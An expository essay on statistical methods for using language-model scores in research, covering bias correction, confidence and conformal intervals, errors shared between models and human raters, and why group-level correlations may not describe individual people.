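Better questions may not be enough to make models' self-reports match their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers formed five very reliable scales, but their correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour averaged only 0.09. The exception was verbosity, at 0.40. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*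 (2025) cautions that the behavioural tests in such research have often not been validated themselves, so a low correlation can result from a flawed test. That explanation is less convincing for Contreras's results, because 151 people rated samples of the models' writing and largely agreed with a panel of LLM judges. A probe could not close this gap by itself either, since the representation behind a model's answer about its wordiness may not be the one that determines how much it writes.

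## The view that single scores should not be interpreted

An economist who studies how news moves share prices may have a language model label thousands of headlines as good or bad for a company, run a regression on the labels, and publish only the result, without looking at any individual label. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) worked out what such a study has to assume in *Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a black box, defined as any procedure that turns one string of text into another, because models change quickly and they wanted conditions that would still apply to the next one.

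The framework starts from a measurement the researcher would trust but that is too expensive to make on every text, such as an expert's careful reading. The LLM score is a cheaper substitute, and its error is the difference between the two. The researcher has to keep these errors from distorting the final estimate, which doesn't require knowing what a score of 0.6 means for the worker who got it.

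Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) state in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that their method is not meant for research that needs to classify individual documents. Someone who takes this limit seriously would use LLM scores only in aggregate and not interpret any single worker's score. Neither Ludwig and colleagues nor the statisticians who developed similar methods forbid interpreting a single score.

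### Correcting an average

Suppose a call-centre company has 10,000 diary transcripts, and a model scores each from 0 to 100 for negative emotion. The scores average 52, with a standard deviation of 15. Trained readers then rate 200 transcripts chosen at random, and their ratings are on average 4 points lower than the model's scores for the same transcripts. If *S* is the model's score, *Y* the readers' rating, *N* the number of transcripts and *n* the number rated, the corrected mean is

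$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated}} (Y_i - S_i)$$

which here is 52 − 4, or 48.

The correction works because, if the readers rated all 10,000 transcripts, their average would equal the model's average plus the average difference between the two. The company knows the model's average exactly and can estimate the average difference from a random sample. This doesn't depend on how the model produced its scores. If they came from a program that counts letters, the differences would be large and erratic, so the corrected mean would be imprecise, but it would not be systematically too high or too low.

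The sample has to be random. If the readers rated only the 200 transcripts they found easiest to follow, the model might be more accurate on those than on the rest, which would make the correction too small. Some transcripts can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance and the researcher weights the ratings accordingly.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a 95% interval for the corrected mean:

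$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{S-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_S}{N}}$$

If the differences between model and readers also have a standard deviation of 15, the two terms under the square root are 225/200 = 1.125 and 225/10,000 = 0.0225. The interval is 48 plus or minus 2.1. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 ratings, so scoring a million transcripts instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

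A single corrected score is far less certain. For a worker whose transcript scored 60, the obvious guess at the readers' rating is 56. But the difference between the model's score and the readers' rating varies across transcripts with a standard deviation of 15, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that. If the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within about 29 points of the average, so the readers' rating could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 85.

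The company needs the readers anyway, so it might ask what the model adds. If the readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 21, their 200 ratings alone would give a margin of 2.9 points. Reaching the margin of 2.1 obtained with the model's scores would take about 390 ratings, so the company needs about 190 fewer readings with the model. If the standard deviation is only 15, the 200 ratings alone give a margin of 2.1, and the model adds nothing. With a worse model, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the readers' ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the scores by a weight that shrinks when they are uninformative. When the standard deviation is 15, the best weight is about one half, and the margin falls to 1.8.

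### Comparing groups

Researchers more often want to compare groups than to estimate an average, and a comparison is biased if the model's errors differ between the groups. Suppose half the company's workers are on the night shift, and the model scores their transcripts 6 points too high and the day shift's 2 points too high. The average error is still 4 points, but the uncorrected difference between the shifts is also 4 points too large. Correcting each shift's scores with ratings from that shift removes this bias. For a regression, Ludwig and colleagues do the equivalent by regressing the scores on the variable of interest, regressing the errors in the rated sample on the same variable, and subtracting the second coefficient from the first.

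Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, gets there by giving each text an artificial outcome:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here *g* is a prediction of the readers' rating, based on the model's score and anything else known about the text. *R* is 1 if the readers rated the text and 0 if they didn't, and *π* is the text's chance of being rated. In the company's sample that chance was 200 in 10,000, or 1 in 50. A transcript with a prediction of 60 keeps the value 60 if it wasn't rated. If the readers rated it 56, its value becomes 60 + 50 × (56 − 60), which is −140. That value is outside the 0 to 100 scale and doesn't describe the worker, but it is the right number for the regression because the transcript also represents 49 others that nobody read.

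Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on bills in the US Congress, which trained coders had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the coders' labels for only 250 of them, and estimated how topics related to facts about the sponsor, such as party. They tested several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and many prompts. The uncorrected estimates were often far from the truth, while the corrected ones were close to it on average, and their 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also more precise than those from the 250 labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

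The correction also makes it harder for a researcher to get a convenient result by trying many prompts and reporting the most interesting answer. With the correction, every prompt leads to an estimate of the same quantity, the one the trusted ratings would give, so switching prompts should mainly change the estimate's precision.

### What uncorrected scores do to findings

Even highly accurate labels need the correction. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a drug causes a side effect, using 10,000 patient records and a true effect of 1.0. One simulated annotator mislabelled 15% of the records at random, and the estimated effect fell to 0.62 because random mistakes blur the difference between the groups. A second was right 93.6% of the time, but the side effects it missed were mostly in treated patients, and the estimate fell to 0.37. A third was right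 93.8% of the time but missed side effects mostly in untreated patients, and the estimate rose to 1.43. The least accurate annotator therefore gave the estimate closest to the true effect. Real errors can also be uneven across groups. Pita cites a study of interviews in which models' errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed.

Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies, using eight models for each. The first was a trial of a reading programme in 30 American elementary schools, in which human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on pupils' argumentative writing. All eight models' scores also showed a benefit, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the graders' estimate, although its scores had a lower correlation with the graders' (0.65) than those of GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest (0.73). The second study had found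 that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Two of the eight models produced the opposite result.

Two reanalyses can't show how common such failures are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 tasks in published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each model's. One such hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

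| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Drawing conclusions at random would have given a risk of about 62%, so the smallest models were not much better than guessing.

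These figures probably overstate the danger for a study done today with a strong model. The best models Baumann and colleagues tested were of GPT-4o's generation, and larger models generally did better. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without some keyword, which is not how most researchers choose their questions. The conclusion drawn from the human labels also counted as the truth even when it was barely statistically significant, so for some of the "wrong" conclusions, a second team of human coders might also have disagreed with the first. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they remained common well away from it, so borderline cases can't explain all of them.

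The results on deliberate misuse are harder to discount. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A reader who sees only the published combination cannot tell whether it was chosen to get the result.

Baumann and colleagues also tried two correction methods, including the one by Egami and colleagues. Both reduced false findings to the expected level, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. This is consistent with the gain in precision that Ludwig and colleagues found, because a corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the ratings alone and still have a much wider interval than the uncorrected estimate. The uncorrected estimate looks precise only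 because it ignores the model's errors, which means that much of its apparent power to detect differences isn't real.

More recent papers propose ways to recover some of the lost precision. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, again found that the choice of measurement could reverse the sign of a result, and that correction restored validity but widened the intervals. They propose combining several open models first, which leaves less error to correct with the ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly recommends averaging over models and prompts, and suggests that experts typically rate 5–10% of the texts. A percentage is an odd rule, though, because precision depends mainly on the number of ratings. Five per cent of 1,000 texts is only 50 ratings, while 5% of a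 million is 50,000, far more than most studies need.

The advice now appears in textbooks for beginners. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) tells researchers to check the labels for systematic error before using them, and demonstrates a software package for each of the two main correction methods.

### When the trusted ratings are wrong

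All of these methods correct the model towards the ratings, so any systematic fault in the ratings ends up in the result. If the company's readers underrate negative emotion by 5 points because they have grown used to complaints, the corrected mean will be 5 points too low. The interval of plus or minus 2.1 does not reflect this error, since it covers only the random error from choosing the 200 transcripts.

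Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the same correction a second time. Ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In the company's case, an expert might review 50 of the 200 transcripts and rate them 3 points higher than the readers did, which would move the corrected mean from 48 to 51. In tests with simulated data and comments from Wikipedia discussions, when the coders' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed texts.

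This approach still relies on the expert's labels being valid. For subjective judgements, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one their review procedure would assign, and add that claims about anything beyond that need a further assumption that the procedure captures it. In the diary example, if the trusted measurement is a reader's rating of the transcript, the corrected mean describes how negative the transcripts sound to readers. If the company wants to know how its workers feel, it has to collect something closer to that, such as the workers' own ratings, and correct towards those. The validity of the result then depends on the questionnaire used to collect those ratings. The LLM scores make the estimate more precise, even though they have no established meaning of their own.

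There may also be no single correct rating. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and models and people tended to disagree about the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. They propose reporting a range of results that allows for the ambiguous texts, instead of correcting towards one set of labels. This is a fair challenge to calling any one set of labels "trusted". But similar rates of agreement don't show that models and people make the same errors. A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other could still be harsher on one group.

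Ludwig and colleagues consider the case in which a researcher can't name any measurement they would trust, even in principle. The researcher could define the concept as whatever a given model returns for a given prompt. There would then be no error to correct, but also no reason to prefer that model and prompt to others that give the opposite answer. Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing the model's labels with experts' labels to find out what the concept should mean. They also want researchers to ask themselves whether no trustworthy measurement exists, or whether they are reluctant to collect even a small sample of one that does.

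### An interval around one score

Even with perfect ratings, a worker whose transcript scored 60 can't learn from the corrected mean how wrong that score is. The average error of 4 points may combine errors of 30 points for some workers and −20 for others. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each score and, like the correction, works for any model.

The company would first subtract 4 points from every score. (For the guarantee to be exact, it should estimate this adjustment from separate ratings.) It would then calculate the distance between the adjusted score and the readers' rating for each of the 200 rated transcripts, and use the 191st smallest distance as the margin. The interval for a new transcript is its adjusted score plus or minus that margin.

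This works because, if the new transcript comes from the same pool as the 200, its distance is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 201. The chance that it is among the 191 smallest is 191/201, or just over 95%. So the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the rating that readers would give the new transcript, however the model produced the score. In this example, the margin would again be about 29 points, but the company would no longer have to assume a bell curve.

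This narrows the gap, because a single score now comes with a valid statement of its accuracy. But the 95% is an average over all transcripts, and over all the samples of 200 that the company might have drawn, so it can hide large differences between transcripts. Suppose nine transcripts in ten are plainly worded and the intervals contain the readers' rating for 99% of them, while the tenth is ironic and the intervals contain the rating only 59% of the time. The overall rate is still 95%, but that figure overstates how reliable the interval is for a worker with an ironic sense of humour.

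Something similar happens with real scores. In *The signal is the ceiling*, OpenAI's models read what about 10,000 baseball fans had written after a game and estimated how each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10. The best combination of model and prompt came within one point for 69% of fans. The more capable models came that close for 83–86% of clearly positive comments, but for only about 42–44% of comments with negative details. A one-point margin of error would therefore be too narrow for most fans who had complained about something, even though it would hold for most fans overall.

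The company could calculate separate margins for different kinds of transcript, if it can recognise the kinds and has enough ratings of each. With fewer than 19 rated transcripts of one kind, the method gives no finite 95% margin. Even narrower groups would not provide a guarantee for each individual transcript, because without assumptions about how errors vary from text to text, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every transcript and still give usefully narrow intervals.

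The guarantee also lapses when new transcripts no longer resemble the rated ones. That could happen if the company switched to another model, or if workers learned that a manager was reading the scores and began to word their entries more carefully. A related problem arises when the model has memorised the texts used to check it. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills, it completed 344 of them word for word. Accuracy measured on such texts could overstate the model's accuracy on bills written later.

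And the interval covers only the readers' rating of one transcript, not how the worker felt or whether the worker feels worse than last week. The company could use workers' own stress ratings instead, but the interval would then predict an answer to a stress question, with whatever faults that answer has.

An interval from 27 to 85 is too wide to support any decision about the worker who scored 60. With a more accurate model and a margin of 10 points, a score of 75 would become an interval from 61 to 81, and a manager could reasonably conclude that readers would also rate that transcript above 60. So a general rule against interpreting single scores is too strict. A score can be read as a prediction of a particular rating if someone has measured how far off such predictions are for texts of that kind.

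## Whether agreement with people shows what a score measures

A model that accurately predicts how readers would rate a transcript may be a poor measure of negative emotion, because the readers may be wrong. On the relational view, agreement with trained raters is strong evidence of validity. Pita counts agreement only as reliability, because a model could produce the same codes by using a shortcut instead of applying the construct.

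What agreement between two measurements shows depends on how different the methods are. Two thermometers from the same factory may share a fault, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent. A thermometer and a block of melting ice are unlikely to share one. An LLM and a human reader fall between these cases. They work differently, but they read the same transcript with the same instructions, and the model learned language from text that people wrote.

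Suppose that the model's scores *S* and the readers' ratings *Y* both depend on negative emotion *C*, on how colourful the worker's language is, *F*, and on random noise *e*:

$$S = a_S C + b_S F + e_S \qquad Y = a_Y C + b_Y F + e_Y$$

If *C*, *F* and the noise are unrelated, and every score has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between model and readers is

$$r_{SY} = a_S a_Y + b_S b_Y$$

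Suppose the model's scores and the readers' ratings both have weights of 0.3 on negative emotion and 0.7 on colourful language. They then correlate with each other at 0.09 + 0.49, or 0.58, although each correlates with negative emotion at only 0.3. They would also correlate at 0.58 if both ignored colourful language and had a weight of 0.76 on negative emotion. Hiring more readers would not help distinguish these cases if they all shared the preference for colourful language.

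### What happened after the speed dates

To detect an error that the model and the raters share, researchers need a fact that neither of them decided. *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used whether pairs of speed daters exchanged contact details afterwards, which 23% did. The study had transcripts of 964 four-minute dates between American students in 2007. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rated each date from 1 to 9 on five questions, including how likely the pair were to exchange details. Four people rated 500 of the transcripts, and a larger group watched the dates on video.

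GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the question and the group of raters, but its predictions of an exchange correlated with the actual exchanges at only 0.12. People who read the transcripts did about as badly, at 0.13, while people who watched the videos reached 0.31.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because the outcome is a yes or no. Ratings that followed a bell curve would correlate with it at only about 0.72, even if the 23% of pairs who made the exchange had received the highest ratings. Adjusting for this limit raises GPT-4's correlation with the outcome from 0.12 to about 0.17, still below its lowest correlation with the human raters.

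Matz and colleagues then used LIWC, the word-counting program, to find which features of the conversations correlated with high ratings and which correlated with an actual exchange.

| Feature of the conversation | Correlation with GPT-4's rating | Correlation with human rating | Correlation with actual exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Auxiliary verbs, such as "is" and "have" | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
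| Negations, such as "not" and "never" | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Number of words | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Positive tone is the clearest candidate for a shared error. GPT-4 and the people both gave higher ratings to cheerful conversations, which were hardly more likely to end in an exchange. Treating negation as a sign of rejection was mostly GPT-4's error, since the human ratings were barely related to negation, though Pita gives it as an example of an error they shared. Word counts can't explain most of GPT-4's judgements, since all 117 LIWC categories together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in them.

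An exchange of contact details is also an imperfect measure of attraction, because both people had to want it and someone can enjoy a date without wanting another. The ratings daters gave straight after each date measure attraction more directly. GPT-4's ratings correlated with these at 0.13 to 0.23, and the transcript readers' ratings at 0.33 on average. The readers therefore picked up more of what the daters felt than GPT-4 did, even though they were no better at predicting whether the daters would exchange contact details. The idea that GPT-4 and the readers only shared a folk theory of romance fits GPT-4 better than it fits the readers.

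GPT-4's ratings of separate features also seem to have contained information that its overall prediction did not use. Matz and colleagues had it rate thirteen features, such as humour and flirtation, and a formula combining those ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in actual exchanges as the overall prediction did. The formula had an advantage, because its weights were fitted to the outcomes themselves. Some of the error in the overall prediction may therefore have come from how GPT-4 combined the features, rather than from a failure to detect them.

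GPT-4 is now an old model. Claude 3, from another company, gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4's at 0.71, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with a current model.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Finding out whose texts a model's errors affect is more informative than counting the errors. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and Bangladeshis living near them talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, and the study used nineteen of their codes, such as religious aspirations and low educational ambition. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 coded the same material, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code. The researchers compared these models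 with iQual, which trains a small model for each code on the sociologists' work.

GPT-3.5 did best of the language models, with a mean F1 of 0.41 on interviews held back for testing, compared with 0.54 for iQual. Its accuracy was 91%, but most of the codes were rare, so a program that never assigned any of them would also have been right about most answers.

According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambition more often than their hosts did. GPT-3.5's codes showed a small, statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction. The model's codes also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions for sons, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of that. By Pita's count, the best language model's errors were related to interviewees' characteristics in ten of the nineteen codes, compared with only one for iQual. Ashwin and colleagues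 added Llama 3 to the version published in a journal in 2025 and kept their conclusion.

Pita argues that the difficulty of the task can't be the cause, because iQual managed the same task. But iQual had learned from hundreds of interviews with these people how the sociologists applied each code, while the language models had only the instructions and four examples. The comparison also can't detect bias in the sociologists' own codes, because it counts any departure from them as an error. If the sociologists had been too quick to see low ambition in refugees, iQual would have learned to do the same, and the test would have found no bias.

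Yang and Wang's simulation is better evidence that high agreement can be misleading, because its annotators were right about 94% of the time but still distorted the estimated effect of a drug. The GPT-3.5 study does not show this, because the model's agreement with the sociologists was low.

### The same question with newer models

*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with newer models, and it also concerns unfamiliar cultures. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, coded 115 features of rituals in 567 passages from ethnographies. The best mean F1 was again 0.41. The match is a coincidence, since the tasks differ, but the difficulty clearly did not end with GPT-3.5. The models did well on features a passage states outright, such as dancing, and badly on those a reader has to infer,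 such as psychological discomfort. They were also less accurate on passages about Oceania than on those about other regions. One expert had coded nearly all the features alone, so some of the disagreement may be due to that expert's own habits.

Two people coded six further features, such as whether participants sang or marched in time. The models did better on the features that the two people agreed on, which suggests that some descriptions are hard for anyone to classify. But the people often missed a behaviour that was there, while the models often reported one that wasn't. Opposite errors like these lower agreement, so an ordinary comparison with human codes can detect them.

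Nakamura and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, make the best current case for counting agreement as evidence of validity. They argue that a model preserves much the same information about a construct as people do if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other and has difficulty with the same texts. To test the second condition, they set aside one of their three human coders at a time and measured the models' agreement with that coder. In the seven studies with the more reliable human codes, this agreement averaged 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 where they didn't. Subject specialists who coded 20 texts from each of two studies showed the same pattern, agreeing with each other 93% of the time on texts the models agreed about and 60% of the time on texts the models disagreed about.

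The researchers also rewrote one vague codebook. Agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models' scores also moved closer to the people's. This is perhaps their strongest evidence, because the new definition should not have changed the scores of a model that relied on a fixed association with the construct's name.

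The models did not always have to meet a high standard, though. The human coders were the researchers themselves, who had not trained or practiced with the codebooks. In the seven less reliable studies, their agreement with each other averaged only 0.28.

Models and people could also find the same texts difficult because they share an error. If they all judged attraction by cheerfulness, they would agree about the cheerful and the gloomy conversations and disagree about the mixed ones, and the results would look just like these. The error would be hardest to notice in the texts that everyone agreed about. A clearer codebook can also raise agreement by making the construct shallower. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they observe that counting a keyword is easy to replicate but usually less valid.

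*Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies in which LLMs assessed second-language learners or gave them feedback. Several found cases where a model's scores resembled those of expert raters but the model emphasised different features of the text. This can happen if, for example, a teacher rewards a clear argument, a model rewards length, and students who argue well also write more. The scores would then usually agree, but they would differ on a short, well-argued essay.

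The review gives no combined estimate of how common such cases are. Of its 52 studies, 42 compared models' scores with people's, but only 11 directly examined whether the scores represented the intended ability. Even the evidence on agreement is thin. Alghamdi and Alghizzi withdrew an earlier average correlation of 0.74, based on 21 studies, because they could not reconstruct it from their records. They could verify and combine correlations from only three studies, which gave an average of 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.75).

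### Agreeing on the order but not the level

A model can also rank things in much the same order as people do but give them different scores. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate twelve fictional students on how likeable and easy to get on with they seemed. The models' rankings of the students correlated at 0.95 on average. When 198 people rated shorter versions of six of the profiles, they put them in much the same order as the models had, but the models rated the attractive profiles higher and the unattractive ones lower than people did.

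The agreement on order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers designed the profiles to fall into three groups of four, ranging from warm and considerate people to entitled and aggressive ones. Two raters who recognised the groups but ordered the profiles within each group at random would correlate at about 0.90 on average. The students are also fictional, so nobody can check whether other people would like them.

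*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) separates the different kinds of agreement more carefully, using 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. At least three reviewers had rated each paper from 1 to 10. The average gap is the model's score minus the reviewers' mean rating, averaged over all papers, so scores above the reviewers' mean can cancel out scores below it. The average distance ignores the direction of each difference, so the differences can't cancel out. Rank correlation compares only the order of the papers. The table shows how DeepSeek-V3.2 did with four sets of instructions.

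| Instructions | Average gap | Average distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | 1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Standard review | 1.330 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
| Reviewer guidelines, plus advice to be selective and choose the lower rating when undecided | 0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| The same, plus past score patterns and an instruction to lower most ratings by about a point | 0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |

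The last set of instructions was the best by average gap, but it produced the order least like the reviewers'. Subtracting 1.33 from every score in the standard condition would have closed the gap without changing any paper's rank. A small gap therefore shows that the model is about as generous as the reviewers overall, but is little evidence of whether it can tell their favourite papers from the rest. The level of the scores would matter if the conference accepted every paper above a fixed score, but not if it accepted the best thousand, which depends only on the order.

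Some of the remaining disagreement followed features of the papers. Qin and colleagues compared the third of papers with the longest titles to the third with the shortest, adjusting for many other characteristics. Relative to the reviewers, all four models they tested scored papers with long titles 0.74 to 0.91 points higher and papers with many formulas 0.10 to 0.29 points lower. The higher scores for long titles look like a fault in the models, though papers with long titles may also differ in other ways. The result for formulas is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may be too easily impressed by mathematics.

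### When the people are wrong

A model that judged better than its human raters would disagree with them where they were wrong, which counts against Alghamdi and Alghizzi's claim that agreement with human raters is necessary for validity.

Even random errors in the human ratings limit how much agreement a model can reach. They don't vary with the model's score, so they add nothing to what the two have in common, but they do spread the ratings out. Since a correlation divides what two measures have in common by how much each one varies, the extra spread lowers it. If *ρ* is reliability, meaning the share of a measure's variance that isn't random error, then

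$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_S\,\rho_Y}$$

In the peer-review data, the reviewers' mean rating was least reliable for papers on societal and ethical questions, with a reliability of about 0.60. If a model's scores were perfectly repeatable and exactly matched the average that an unlimited number of reviewers would give, its true correlation would be 1, but its observed correlation with the reviewers' mean rating would be √0.60, or about 0.78. The shortfall of 0.22 would come from the reviewers' inconsistency, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the model.

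DeepSeek's best correlation, over all fields, was 0.423. Dividing by 0.78 raises it to about 0.54, though the formula applies only roughly to rank correlations. Noisy reviews explain some of the disagreement, but far from all of it. SciBERT, a much smaller model that Qin and colleagues trained on the reviewers' ratings, reached a rank correlation of 0.607 on papers it had not seen in training, so the papers' text contains more information about the ratings than DeepSeek used. SciBERT had learned from thousands of examples what these reviewers reward, including anything they reward by mistake, so its higher correlation is not a good reason to think it judges research better than DeepSeek.

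The formula corrects only for random error. If reviewers consistently overrate papers with many equations, their agreement counts towards reliability even though it reflects a shared mistake. That mistake lowers the observed correlation for a model that doesn't make it and raises the correlation for a model that does. The corrected figure therefore estimates how well a model's scores match the reviewers' shared opinion, which may differ from the quality of the papers.

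### Cases that would expose a shared error

Agreement with careful raters shows that a model can stand in for those raters on similar texts, at least on average. Errors that the model and the raters share become a problem when the claim is about the speaker and not just about how a transcript sounds to readers.

To find errors that readers share with a model, researchers need cases where the construct and the suspected shortcut would lead to different scores, and an ordinary sample contains few of these. Suppose that out of 100 call-centre workers, 45 feel bad and complain in their diaries, 45 feel fine and don't complain, five feel fine but complain anyway, and five feel bad but don't mention it. A model that responds only to complaints would be right about 90 of the workers. Readers who made the same mistake would agree with the model about all 100. Only the ten workers whose diaries don't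 match their mood can reveal the error, so a good study would look for more people like them. Identifying them takes information from outside the diaries, such as the workers' own reports of how they feel, because the readers misjudge the same workers as the model.

In an older experiment that Pita describes, McCoy and colleagues trained several models, including the early language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" and "The judge resigned". The models were right less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators. In this case people did not share the models' error, so their answers were enough to expose it.

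Researchers who check only disagreements can easily miss shared errors. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample and then concentrate on texts the models disagree about. This is an efficient way to find ambiguous texts and vague rules, but the second step would miss errors the models share, because the models agree on those texts. Researchers should also check some texts that the models and people agree about, especially where outside information suggests that the shared answer is wrong.

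For speed dates, the useful cases are cheerful conversations that led nowhere and subdued ones between people who liked each other. The transcripts may not show who liked whom, so poor ratings on these dates would not prove that the model and the readers shared an error. But a sensible rater who couldn't tell would give both kinds of date similar, middling ratings. If the model and the readers confidently rated the cheerful dates higher, they would be making the same mistake about tone. If they rated the subdued dates higher, cheerfulness could not explain their agreement, and it would be more plausible that both had recognised attraction.

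## Whether evidence from groups fixes the meaning of one person's score

Suppose researchers had ruled out shared errors and shown that workers with higher negative-emotion scores are more stressed than workers with lower scores. A manager who sees one worker's score rise from 0.5 to 0.6 wants to know whether that worker is more stressed than before, and comparisons between workers can suggest the wrong answer. The table gives invented data for three workers on three days each. The first number is the model's score for negative emotion, and the second is the worker's own stress rating from 0 to 10.

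| Worker | Lowest-scoring day | Middle day | Highest-scoring day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2, stress 3 | 0.3, stress 2 | 0.4, stress 1 |
| Ben | 0.4, stress 5 | 0.5, stress 4 | 0.6, stress 3 |
| Carla | 0.6, stress 7 | 0.7, stress 6 | 0.8, stress 5 |

Workers who complain more on average are also more stressed on average, so the workers' average scores and average stress correlate at 1. But each worker is less stressed on days when they complain more, perhaps because complaining is a relief, so the correlation within each worker is −1. When Ben's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, his stress falls from 4 to 3. A line fitted to all nine pairs would predict that his stress rises to 4.6.

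The nine pairs correlate at 0.6, which describes none of the three workers. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows that a correlation across people at one time mixes the correlation between people's averages with the correlation within people. If *k* is the share of a measure's variance that comes from differences between people's averages, the mixture in a simple case like this one is

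$$r = \sqrt{k_S k_Y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-k_S)(1-k_Y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here *k* is 0.8 for both the scores and the stress ratings, so the result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. A study that measured each worker only once could not separate the two parts.

Real data can behave like this too. Experienced typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) reports brain scans of more than 4,000 young people, taken during a task in which they sometimes had to stop themselves from pressing a button. In some brain areas, activity and reaction time were related in opposite directions across people and within a person. The two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity, which may account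 for part of the difference.

### Why group results may not carry over

A year before they published their causal definition of validity, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the usual statistical models of tests explain why people differ from one another but leave open how any one person arrives at an answer. Such a model can support the claim that Einstein scored higher than John because he was more intelligent, but not the claim that intelligence produced Einstein's answers. The model treats his intelligence as a constant, and a constant can't explain variation. Two people with the same score may also have reached it differently. John might miss a question because he forgets the pattern, while Peter, who is equally intelligent, misses it because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

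A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people: someone who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues thought that mood, arousal and anxiety might work this way, but they expected such constructs to be uncommon in psychology and wanted researchers to check by measuring the same person repeatedly. Their later causal definition doesn't remove the need for this check. A score could meet that definition because differences between workers cause differences in their scores, and still be no use for tracking one worker from day to day.

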